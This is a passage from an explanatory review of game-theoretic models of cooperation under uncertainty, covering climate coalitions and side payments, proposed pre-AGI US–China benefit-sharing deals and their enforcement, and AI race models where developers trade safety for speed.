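
### Uncertainty about costs

Countries may also be unsure how expensive their own cuts will be. Finus and Pintassilgo model this by giving every country the same stake but different costs. Under full learning only two countries join, as before, but this time they are the two with the highest costs, because the others are more tempted to free-ride.

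Even so, learning helps more here than when stakes are uncertain. A country that knows its costs can cut emissions more if cutting is cheap and less if it is expensive, whether or not it belongs to the agreement. With eight or more countries, this advantage outweighs the loss of one coalition member, so countries do better under full learning than under no learning. They do best under partial learning, which gives them both the larger coalition and the information.

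The table uses all countries' combined payoff to compare each kind of learning with no learning. Side payments are transfers between members, which can change who is willing to join.

| What countries don't know | Learning before joining | Learning after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits most, without side payments | Worse | Same with three countries, worse with more |
| Who benefits most, with side payments | Same with three, worse with four to nine, better with ten or more | Same with three, worse with more |
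| How large everyone's benefit is | Better | Better |
| Who pays most, without side payments | Worse with up to seven, better with eight or more | Better |
| Who pays most, with side payments | Better | Better |

This is why Finus and Pintassilgo call the conditions under which knowing the stakes harms cooperation an exception. Na and Shin's result requires countries to be uncertain mainly about who will benefit and unable to compensate one another. Actual governments are also unsure how much damage climate change will do overall and what it will cost to prevent. But calling the conditions an exception depends on a judgement about which uncertainties matter most, which the models can't settle. If governments came to agree on the global damage but still disputed which regions would suffer it, the exception might describe climate talks quite well.

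### Paying the countries that have little to gain

The coalition in the three-country example collapses once the countries learn their stakes, because the country with a stake of 1 gets nothing from it. The three countries together get 54 if they all cooperate, which is more than the 51 needed to give each one what it could get by leaving, but too large a share goes to the country with a stake of 3.

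Finus and Pintassilgo use a scheme that gives each member what it could get by leaving, then divides the rest. If the three countries split the remaining 3 equally, they get 11.5, 19 and 23.5. To reach these amounts, the country with the largest stake pays 11.5 to the one with the smallest and 1 to the one in the middle. Each gets 1 more than it would by leaving, so all three join even though they know their stakes.

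With more countries, differences between them can help. Four members with stakes of 1, 2, 3 and 8 would fall 1 short of what they need to keep everyone in. If the largest stake is 9 instead, they have 12.5 to spare. In that case, the three smaller countries would together lose 212.5 by joining without compensation, while the large one would gain 225, so it can afford to compensate them. The cuts it pays for are cheap because countries with small stakes would cut very little on their own, and their first units of cuts cost almost nothing.

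Coalitions of more than three countries can form this way when there are at least nine countries with stakes numbered from 1 upwards. With ten or more, the countries do better on average if they learn their stakes before joining than if they never learn them. This reverses Na and Shin's conclusion, although still only some of the countries join.

Fujita (2005), in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, had already called Na and Shin's result questionable because it ruled out side payments. Even a small difference between the three countries' stakes breaks the full coalition without side payments, but three countries can always cooperate after learning if side payments are allowed. Side payments can't keep four identical countries in the coalition, but they can sometimes keep in four very different ones. Fujita finds that they would do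 so if the countries' shares of the total benefit were 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, but not if they were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%.

Fujita also considers a harsher rule, under which the whole agreement ends if any country leaves. Any number of countries can then sustain full cooperation, before or after learning, as long as side payments are available. In the three-country example, the country with a stake of 1 would get 5.5 rather than 10.5 by leaving, so the others could keep it in for about half as much. However, Kolstad notes that the remaining countries may not carry out threats of this kind. Once a member has left, the others may do better by continuing to cooperate without it, and a member considering leaving knows this.

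Side payments also have political limits. The countries with the largest stakes must pay, and they may not be the richest. Kolstad gives the example of a climate agreement that mostly benefits poor countries in the South while rich countries in the North bear the cost of cutting emissions. The South would then have to pay the North, which he calls "obviously a political non-starter". If the rich countries refused to join without payment and the poor ones couldn't afford it, the agreement would fail.

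The models also assume that once countries learn their stakes, everyone knows everyone else's. If each country learned only its own, stakes would be private information, and a country with a large stake might claim a small one so that it would be paid instead of paying. Guaranteeing each member what it could get by leaving might then take more than the coalition had.

### What the evidence can show

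Little evidence bears directly on whether countries cooperate better before or after they learn their stakes. Some comes from more realistic simulations. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) used a climate model with large differences between world regions and uncertainty about both benefits and costs. When regions could compensate one another, its conclusions about learning were much more positive than those of simpler models. This suggests that learning doesn't inevitably harm cooperation in a world as unequal as the real one, but it is still a prediction about how governments would behave.

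*On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which people decided whether to join groups that would contribute to a shared benefit. As the theory predicts, few joined when the rules required members to act fully in the group's interest. This supports the pessimistic view of free-riding, but the experiment was not designed to test the effect of learning.

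Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo (2021), in *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements*, put people behind a veil of ignorance in a game in which players take turns deciding how much to leave for later players. The veil was very effective at getting them to agree on a sustainable path, but it was harder to get them to keep to it voluntarily, because even small incentives to defect undermined compliance. This resembles the case of the country that learns too late that its stake is only 1, though a game about successive generations is only a loose guide to which countries would sign a treaty.

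Treaty histories give mixed evidence, partly because they involve different kinds of uncertainty. Kolstad describes a study of international agreements to control infectious diseases, in which the economist Richard Cooper found that governments cooperated only once they were less uncertain about whether the measures would work. This uncertainty was mainly about the problem as a whole, so his finding doesn't contradict the argument that not knowing how gains will be distributed can help cooperation. The political scientist Oran Young made that argument about environmental treaties in the 1990s, but without a formal model. Carsten Helm later supported it with a two-country model applied to acid rain, in which the countries cooperate while they expect their stakes to be alike and stop once they know how their stakes differ. The model shows that the argument is consistent but doesn't establish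 that acid rain treaties worked this way.

Kyoto is harder to interpret. When President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, he cited the risk of harm to consumers and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". The European Union acknowledged much the same scientific uncertainty but concluded that delay would be dangerous. Bush may have been waiting for better information, in which case uncertainty worked against the treaty. Or he may have already known enough about the likely costs to the United States to want to leave, in which case the veil had already lifted. Either way, the United States could still withdraw after signing the protocol in 1998, whereas the models do not allow countries to withdraw once they have joined.

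## A proposed US–China deal to share power before either leads in AI

Some writers think rivals should agree now to share the benefits of AI, while none of them knows who will end up ahead. Their reason is that a country might leave an agreement on advanced AI because it was about to gain the power to rule the others. A country that leaves a climate treaty can still benefit from other countries' cuts, but it doesn't gain that power.

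The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of this suggestion in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's notes on the book, he thought the parties should start collaborating before they knew who would gain most from it. He expected this to be hard because few people would yet see why the project mattered. In the meantime, he proposed that people endorse a "common good principle", under which developers would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. One member of the reading group replied that everyone would support the principle until somebody gained an advantage. If both are right, governments have to negotiate after they start taking the technology seriously but before they know who is winning, and that period may be short.

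Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, compare such an agreement to insurance. Nobody is sure who will build advanced AI, or where or when. Most people also value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Judging by what they know now, almost everyone would therefore be better off with a scheme that redistributed some of the winner's gains.

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, considers a deal between the United States and China made before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems would rapidly improve AI. It assumes that without a deal one of the two powers will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that both know this, and that they agree on each side's odds of gaining it.

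### What an even gamble is worth

In Forethought's example, each power controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000.

Forethought assumes that each power values resources by their logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0. A gamble with an even chance of either is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, which is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. The deal offers 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

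If the United States has probability p of winning, its certainty equivalent is 10^(4p) units and China's is 10^(4(1 − p)). Neither will accept less than its own certainty equivalent, so the gain from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both receive their minimums.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US will accept | Least China will accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
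| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but it becomes more one-sided as the odds move away from even. The United States values its 5,000 units from an even split at about 3.7, and it values competing at 4p, where p is its chance of winning. It therefore prefers an even split until p reaches about 92%. By the same reasoning, China prefers an even split as long as p is above about 8%.

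This is a remarkably wide range. A government that was nine times as likely to win as its rival would still rather have half.

### How much depends on risk aversion

If the two governments instead value every unit equally, the even gamble is worth about 5,000 units to each, the same as the deal, so neither gains by signing. If the odds were 60 to 40 in its favor, the United States would want 6,000 units and reject an even split.

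A less extreme assumption is that governments value resources by their square root, so four times as much is worth twice as much to them.

| How governments value resources | What the even gamble is worth | Range of US chances at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| Square root | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
| Every unit equally | 5,000 | 50% only |

It is hard to say which row describes real governments. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn point out that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of power over ten people's lives. That seems right, but people who reach the top of a government may be unusually fond of power. A leader who wants his ideology to prevail everywhere may also value the second half of the world's resources as much as the first. According to *Superintelligence 28*, Bostrom noted that extra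 resources might keep their value better in future, for instance if they could buy more years of life and not just more entertainment.

The logarithm also makes the result depend heavily on how much the loser keeps. Suppose the winner would leave its rival 1,000 of the 10,000 units, perhaps from generosity or because taking the last tenth wasn't worth the trouble. The even gamble would then be worth 3,000 units instead of 100, and the United States would reject an even split once its chance of winning passed about 73%. If there is instead an 80% chance that neither power will dominate and each will get 5,000 units anyway, and a 10% chance that each will win, having no deal is worth about 2,290 units to each, so a deal is still worth having but adds much less.

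Forethought's example leaves out the damage the contest itself could do. If each power would lose the equivalent of 1,000 units to sabotage, war or accidents while racing for dominance, even governments indifferent to risk would gain from a deal. Both would then accept an even split as long as the American chance of winning was between 40% and 60%. As in Fearon's model, the case for some agreement therefore doesn't depend on risk aversion, though the case for equal shares at very unequal odds does.

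### News that arrives before the contract

A homeowner can insure against lightning only until it strikes. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that an early forecast could also take away the chance to insure. He wrote that people who dislike risk might pay a knowledgeable outsider "not to reveal, in advance of market trading, which state will obtain", meaning which outcome will occur.

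A second example from Forethought shows why. One of two parties will get 100 units and the other 25, with equal chances, and each party's utility is the square root of the resources it ends up with. Without a deal, each values its gamble the same as a guaranteed 56.25 units. If they agree to split the total equally, each is sure of 62.5. But if they learn the result before they sign, the party due 100 has no reason to share, and the deal is lost. Before learning it, each would have given up as much as 6.25 units to keep the result from coming out before they signed.

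The announcement does no harm if it comes after the parties have signed a binding contract. Early news isn't always harmful either. Hirshleifer's traders could only exchange what they already had. He added that if people can also use the news to make better investments, this gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, later identified a class of economies without production in which better information makes everyone worse off.

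Hirshleifer also found that a single trader who learned the news privately could make a large profit, mostly at other people's expense. Each government has a similar temptation to find out before the talks whether it will win, even though both would be better off if neither knew.

Forethought uses a related argument to claim that waiting always reduces the expected gain from a deal, whatever the odds are today. If both powers weigh the evidence properly, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because its current estimate would already reflect any shift it expected. But the gain from a deal falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance back, so the expected gain shrinks as news arrives.

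How much the powers would lose by waiting depends on how they would bargain later. Suppose the odds are even now, but next year both will learn that one of them has a 90% chance of winning. The gain from a deal will then be 6,016 units instead of 9,800. If they would split that gain equally, the stronger power would get 6,989 units and the weaker one 3,011. Before they know which will be stronger, that prospect is worth about as much to each as a guaranteed 4,590 units, slightly less than the 5,000 each could have today. But if the stronger power could make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it would leave its rival with 2.5 units, and the prospect would be worth only about 160. If they will instead learn that one side has a 99% chance, they would lose a lot by waiting even if they split the gain equally, because the prospect would be worth about 2,050.

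A power that is already ahead might prefer to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance, which will soon move to either 70% or 90%, and the powers always split the gain equally. Signing today would give the United States 5,789 units, but waiting is worth the equivalent of 6,091 to it, so it waits. China would get 4,211 from signing today, and waiting is worth only 3,759 to it. China could therefore offer the United States 6,150 now and keep 3,850, which would leave both better off than waiting. Forethought concludes from this kind of reasoning that both sides should want an early deal, because the weaker side can offer the stronger one a larger share to sign now.

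All of this assumes that the two governments have the same estimate of the odds. Their estimates may differ because either could have an unreleased model that the other doesn't know about. Suppose the American chance is either 95% or 5%, each equally likely. If neither government knows which, they will agree to an even split. If only the United States knows, it will refuse an even split when its chance is 95%. So if it accepts, China can infer that the American chance is 5%, and would rather gamble than take half.

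The two countries could still agree on terms that didn't depend on what the United States knew. If the United States received 6,400 units whether it was strong or weak, it would accept either way, so its acceptance would reveal nothing. China would keep 3,600, far more than the 100 that the gamble is worth to it. Private information would then change the terms without preventing a deal, and China would have to offer as much as it would to a strong rival. With less risk aversion, there might be no such terms.

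### When a deal survives what the parties learn later

Signing early protects the deal from later news about relative power only if the deal is binding, and nobody can force a great power to keep an agreement. In the earlier dispute between A and B, fighting would have taken 0.1 from each side, whoever won. An even split would have suited both while neither knew whether A's chance of winning, p, was 0.7 or 0.3.

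Suppose they sign one and then learn that p is 0.7. War is now worth 0.6 to A, and the treaty gives it only 0.5, so A has reason to break it. B might accept new terms rather than go to war with a 0.3 chance of winning. That would avoid war, but B would lose the protection it signed the treaty to get. If fighting cost each side at least 0.2, war would be worth no more than 0.5 to A, so A's threat to fight would not be credible and the treaty would hold.

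More generally, let s be A's share under the treaty. A will keep to it, whatever the two states learn, if s is at least the highest value p could turn out to have, minus A's cost of fighting. B will keep to it if s is no more than the lowest value p could have, plus B's cost. Some share satisfies both conditions only if

highest possible p − lowest possible p ≤ A's cost + B's cost.

A treaty can survive any news only if the possible swing in the odds is no larger than the two states' combined costs of fighting. In the example, the swing is 0.4 and the combined costs are 0.2, so no treaty can survive both discoveries. If each state's cost were 0.2, only an even split could survive both.

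This condition is discouraging for AI. A decisive strategic advantage would bring one side's chance of winning close to 1, so the swing would be as large as possible, and that side might win with little loss.

It assumes, however, that both states are indifferent to risk. A risk-averse government will keep a treaty for longer. If the United States values resources by their logarithm, and would have only 1 unit left after a failed attempt to break away, it should keep an even split until it is about 92% sure of succeeding, which is the same limit that determined whether it would sign. The treaty could therefore last even if one side became much more likely to succeed, but not if its success became nearly certain. A power that was sure of taking all 10,000 units would keep to 5,000 only if it stood to lose at least half of them by breaking the treaty.

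A more modest promise would be much easier to keep. Suppose the two powers agree only that the winner will give the loser 1% of the total, or 100 units. Before they know who will win, this raises the value of the gamble from 100 units to about 995. The winner gives up so little that breaking the promise would be worthwhile only if it were 99.9% sure of getting away with it. The promise would still leave one power dominant, so it would not satisfy anyone who wants to prevent that. But if governments fear total defeat as much as the logarithm implies, guaranteeing the loser a small share would relieve much of that fear, and the winner would be far less tempted to break the promise than if it had to give up a large share.

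### What could hold it in place

Forethought accepts that reputational damage and sanctions would not deter a country that could dominate by breaking the deal. It considers several ways to maintain a deal, which work by keeping each side's chance of a successful breakaway low or by ensuring that a side that breaks the deal loses a lot.

One option is for the two powers to grow in step. Each would watch the other and retaliate against small violations, so that neither got far enough ahead to win outright. This works only if each side can observe the other's capabilities, no single violation is decisive, and both care enough about the future. Forethought compares it to the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that both countries remained vulnerable. The two AI powers might likewise each leave the other a way to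 disable its systems, which is the idea behind deterrence by sabotage.

Growing in step would work only if monitoring could catch cheating before the balance shifted far. Suppose a cheating power starts with an even chance of success and can secretly add five percentage points a month. If it will break away only when it is 92% sure of success, its rival has more than eight months to notice. If it doesn't mind risk and would lose a tenth of the total by breaking away, it will break away at 60%, after two months. Forethought concedes that a power might be able to build up the decisive technologies secretly, which could make the arrangement too fragile.

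A deal could also expire. It might cover only resources that will be useful in the next twenty years, with a promise to renegotiate near the end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its members didn't know how valuable Antarctica would be, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But if one power is much stronger when the deal expires, the new terms will reflect its strength, and the weaker side will lose most of the insurance. Both powers would know this from the start and might race to become the stronger one, so an expiry date could bring back the contest that the deal was meant to prevent.

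AI might allow governments to bind themselves in new ways. Each could hand some decisions to a system designed to retaliate in proportion to any breach, even when retaliating no longer served its owner's interests. A government could also install a system that would damage its own side if it broke the deal. In the condition above, this would make the penalty for a breach as large as the parties liked. However, the rival would have to be sure that the system would impose the penalty and that its owner couldn't secretly switch it off. Forethought admits that this only moves the problem of observation from the rival's capabilities to its enforcement system.

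The two powers could instead build an enforcer together, such as a military force controlled by AI systems designed to uphold the treaty. Human governments have never managed this, because an enforcer strong enough to be useful is also worth capturing. Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to check, but nobody has shown that this is possible. The powers could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy, until neither could easily manage without the other. The reading-group member who expected a leader to stop sharing thought such early entanglement was the only hope.

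Forethought is "fairly unsure" whether these mechanisms would work, though more hopeful than not, and says they could support one another. It also worries that leaders would find the most promising ones too strange to rely on.

### Ignorance before signing, observation afterwards

Most of these methods of enforcement require each power to see a good deal of the other's AI, but the deal depends on neither knowing who will win. Signing first and inspecting later could resolve this conflict if someone would enforce the treaty, as someone would enforce the contracts of Hirshleifer's traders. Two great powers have no such enforcer, so inspections that reveal who is ahead can weaken the treaty.

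As with the arms inspections that Coe and Vaynman studied, the US and China would want to check each other's conduct while learning as little as possible about the balance of strength. This is hard with AI because the best way to check that a rival has not secretly trained a more powerful model is to examine its models closely, which would also reveal how strong it is.

Growing in step makes this harder still, because the powers would have to measure the balance to preserve it. If inspectors found that one side's chance had risen to 0.6, the powers would have to slow that side down under the treaty, or help the other catch up, before the gap grew large enough to matter. The stronger power would have to accept this just as it was becoming less afraid of its rival.

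Before the two powers promise to maintain the current balance, they also have to agree what it is, and an audit to settle this could show that one of them is well ahead. They could agree on equal shares first and carry out the audit afterwards, but each would have to sign without knowing whether the inspections would work. How much an audit could safely reveal depends on attitudes to risk. If both governments valued resources by their logarithm, they could learn that the odds were 70 to 30 and still both want half. If they valued resources by their square root, 70 to 30 would be about the most uneven odds at which both would accept this. If they valued every unit equally, the treaty would fail unless breaking it led to heavy losses.

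### The case for waiting

The usual advice is to delay decisions that could shape the distant future until people understand more. Forethought considers this a serious objection to early deals. It distinguishes between regretting how a deal turned out, which is a normal part of insurance, and realising later that the reasoning was poor even given what the parties knew. Its examples of the second kind mostly concern individuals. In one, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers in the 1990s representing a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

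Governments have more advice than the Russian voucher holders did, but they may be no better at valuing something nobody has seen. If they divide control of computing power equally and algorithms turn out to matter more, one government could still end up much more powerful than the other. If they waited, they could find out what was worth dividing. Hirshleifer weighed this gain from better investment against the loss of insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, describes a similar trade-off for economies without insurance contracts, in which public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to share risks in the market.

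A deal could leave some questions open, for example by including a clause that voids it if an agreed AI model later judges it poorly conceived. Forethought suggests such a clause mainly for private deals, along with a cap on how much of their future resources people can commit. In the comments on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post introducing the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why the powers shouldn't go further and agree only on general principles, leaving wiser people or systems to interpret them later. He suspected that wise deals would look quite different from any that Forethought describes.

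However, a power that had just pulled ahead would have every reason to exploit this flexibility by arguing that the original deal was misconceived or that its principles entitled it to more. The parties would have to agree in advance on who would settle such disputes, and the stronger one would have to obey a ruling against it. If an escape clause released both powers whenever the balance changed, the deal would no longer insure either against falling behind. A narrower clause could let an arbitrator redefine the resources to be divided while leaving the shares fixed.

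Waiting could also give the governments time to develop and test ways of enforcing a deal. Suppose a treaty signed now would have a 50% chance of lasting, while one signed in three years would have a 90% chance because monitoring would be better. If there is a 25% chance that one side will be dominant by then, waiting gives a 67.5% chance of a lasting treaty (0.75 × 0.9), which is better than signing now. If that risk is 50%, the chance falls to 45% and waiting is worse. The governments might also be able to sign a weak treaty now and strengthen it as monitoring improves, unless an early failure would make them too suspicious to try again. Forethought makes the related point that a deal can be worth making even if it may collapse.

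Another commenter on the forum post, OscarD, thought that two separate blocs might threaten or fight each other, and that the United States and China should instead build a single superintelligence over which both had some influence. This would also deal with enforcement, since neither country would have its own system to use if it broke away. Each government might agree because it expected a fair process of moral reflection to prove it right, so a disagreement could help this deal, unlike Forethought's. Michael Dickens replied that if the two governments were willing to cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

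Dickens's proposal would postpone the division of power, so governments would not have to decide on shares before anyone understands them. They would still need verification from the start, because a government that kept working in secret could end the shared uncertainty by itself. If safety research took many years, one country might come to seem much more likely to win once building resumed. The governments would then be negotiating under the conditions Forethought wants to avoid, unless they had already agreed on at least a minimum share for the loser.

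## AI races in which developers give up safety for speed

If the United States and China never make a deal, each must decide how many precautions to take while building advanced AI. Precautions take time, so a developer that skips some is more likely to finish first, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself. Information about a rival matters in this race because it affects how much safety each side is willing to give up, rather than which offers it makes or accepts.

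In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in which teams can give up safety for speed. In it, the risk of disaster can rise as teams learn more about their rivals' capabilities, and even about their own. They call this an information hazard, meaning harm that comes from spreading true information.

### A race between two teams

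Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working safely and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

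A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's safe success depends on enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team values the rival's success as much as its own, and at an enmity of 1, it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1, so each team cares only about its own chance of a safe win. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety and each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cut its safety level to 0.8 would win about 60% of the time, but a fifth of those wins would end in disaster. Its chance of a safe win would fall from 50% to about 48%, so neither team cuts safety and there is no risk of disaster.

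When each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, each chooses, in equilibrium, a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8 and wins 80% of the time, which gives it a 64% chance of a safe win. That chance would be only 60% if the team chose complete safety, or if it lowered its safety level to 0.6 to be sure of winning. Weaker teams take bigger risks. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.2. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the race ends in disaster 33% of the time.

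If capabilities are public, the teams respond to the gap between them. For example, the leader might have a capability of 1.6 and the laggard 1.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 1.1, and the laggard could beat it by choosing a safety level just under 0.4. The two would then take turns cutting safety until the laggard had none left. The leader ends with a safety level of 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%, compared with 20% if the leader had not known how close its rival was.

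If the laggard's capability were 0.5 instead, it could not catch up even by dropping every precaution. A leader that knew this would choose complete safety, and the risk would fall from 20% to zero.

In this example, publicity raises the risk if the laggard has more than half the leader's capability, and lowers it otherwise. The two cases are equally likely, but the average risk rises from 33% to 42%. It rises because a narrower lead always makes the leader more dangerous, but a lead larger than 1 can't make it any safer, since a leader that is 1 ahead is already completely safe.

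### How the result depends on the race

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following risks for other races.

| Race | Capabilities unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same with a maximum capability of 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| The same with an enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, maximum capability 0.5, enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
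| Five teams, maximum capability 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When the maximum capability is higher, skill matters more than cutting corners, so every race becomes safer or stays equally safe. The improvement is larger when capabilities are private. A winner that knows only its own capability is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rival is even weaker. When capabilities are public, two strong teams can also be reckless if their capabilities are close.

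Public information is not always the most dangerous. In the fourth race, where teams gain a lot by cutting corners but don't much mind losing, it is safer than private information. In the fifth, the number of teams matters far more than what they know. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also recommend merging teams and building trust between them.

Complete ignorance is the safest case throughout, but it is hard to arrange because a team usually knows something about its own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. A company that can measure how much each new model improves on the last probably knows more than that.

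The percentages are not forecasts. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, but few governments would consider a rival's victory as bad as human extinction. Still, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. It also points out that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe. The model leaves out such disagreement by assuming that all teams know how much danger each safety level involves. If they disagreed, the most optimistic team would probably take the fewest precautions and so be more likely to win.

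### When the better team can lose

In this model, a team that is ahead by the smallest margin always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker team may happen to try the right idea first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore add chance to the model. They call capability minus safety a state's performance, k, and use a logistic formula for the outcome:

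chance that state 1 wins = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

Here m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. If m is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning. The same lead gives it a 73% chance if m is 10 and a 99% chance if m is 50. The earlier model is the case in which m is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high once they are improving a technology they already understand.

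They compare unknown, private and public capabilities for two states with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. When decisiveness is close to zero, both states choose complete safety whatever they know, because reducing safety would hardly improve their chances of winning. The risk rises as the race becomes more decisive. It is never higher when capabilities are unknown than when they are private. Public information is safer than private information until decisiveness (m) reaches about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Above that, public information is more dangerous.

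The figure of 6 applies only to these settings, and the extra danger from making capabilities public does not keep growing. If the better performer always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public, and 20% when capabilities are unknown.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In this model, making capabilities public leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but to cut safety sharply if they discover they are close. For example, suppose that both states' capabilities are public, enmity is 1 and decisiveness is 10. If the two states are equal, each chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If one is ahead by 1, it chooses a safety level of about 0.9 and wins 89% of the time, and the overall risk is about 18%.

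If decisiveness is 5, equal states choose a safety level of 0.4, and the risk between them falls to 60%. At 2, they choose complete safety. Rivals who know they are equal are very sensitive to decisiveness because a small cut in safety gains them a lot only when the race is decisive. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability is less sensitive, because it can't tell whether a small cut would decide the race even when luck matters little. Publicity therefore becomes the safer condition as decisiveness falls.

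A state that is far behind can still be careless. In the example with a gap of 1 and a decisiveness of 10, the laggard's safety level is about 0.11, lower than it would be between equals. The risk is still low because the leader is careful and usually wins. If enmity were 0.5, the laggard would choose a safety level of about 0.6, because it would lose more by spoiling the leader's success.

People playing a simplified race also seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game from Domingos and Han in which a company moves forward by 1 if it develops safely and by 1.5 if it doesn't, but each unsafe step raises the chance that it suffers a setback if it wins. In a similar race with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that unsafe choices depended on players' position and on what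 their rivals did. Players were more careful when unsafe choices could make a setback very likely, but many still took risks. A setback in Domingos and Han's game harms only the winner, so the game can't show how players would treat a disaster that harmed everybody.

### Disasters that losers cause

In the model so far, only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. But a losing state may also carry out dangerous tests, or finish its own system soon afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making the overall level of safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, with the loser's weight between zero and one-half.

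In the simulations, the risk rises steadily with the loser's weight, at a decisiveness of both 5 and 10 and regardless of what the states know. One reason is that each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, much as a country gets only part of the benefit of cutting its emissions. Another is that losers tend to be weaker states, which take more risks.

The increase can be large. With the same capabilities and enmity as before, if the better performer always wins and capabilities are unknown, Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula gives a risk of 20% when only the winner matters and 56% when the two states matter equally. Learning that a hostile rival is far behind is less reassuring when both states matter, because the rival can do damage without winning. They suggest sharing technology with states that have little chance of winning, or paying them to stay out of the race.

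### Missiles, satellites and the first atomic bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with past technology races. In the 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up, but he offered no proof. American planners thought they were behind but didn't know by how much, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

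In this example, the United States was ahead and raced because it believed a bluff. That doesn't fit the point the example is meant to show, which is that private information makes a distant laggard reckless. Reliable information would have calmed the United States by showing that it was the leader, so the example supports openness for a different reason than the model does.

The space race that followed the launch of Sputnik in 1957 is an example of a public race between close rivals. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until everyone could see that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States put its own satellite into orbit four months after Sputnik. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not provoke a race. Most states that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty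 instead of trying to catch up.

These examples are consistent with the model, but they are weak tests of it. The Americans clearly worked faster after Sputnik, but that doesn't show how much safety they gave up. South Africa was far weaker than the superpowers, so its secrecy can't have concealed a close race with them. Its neighbours might have had other reasons not to build a bomb.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness better. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb would work and about how long it would take to build. The United States spent heavily, kept its work secret and went ahead with the first test in 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared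 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues had calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to growing certainty about the technology. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at about the same time as decisiveness.

### Whether uncertainty makes a pause easier

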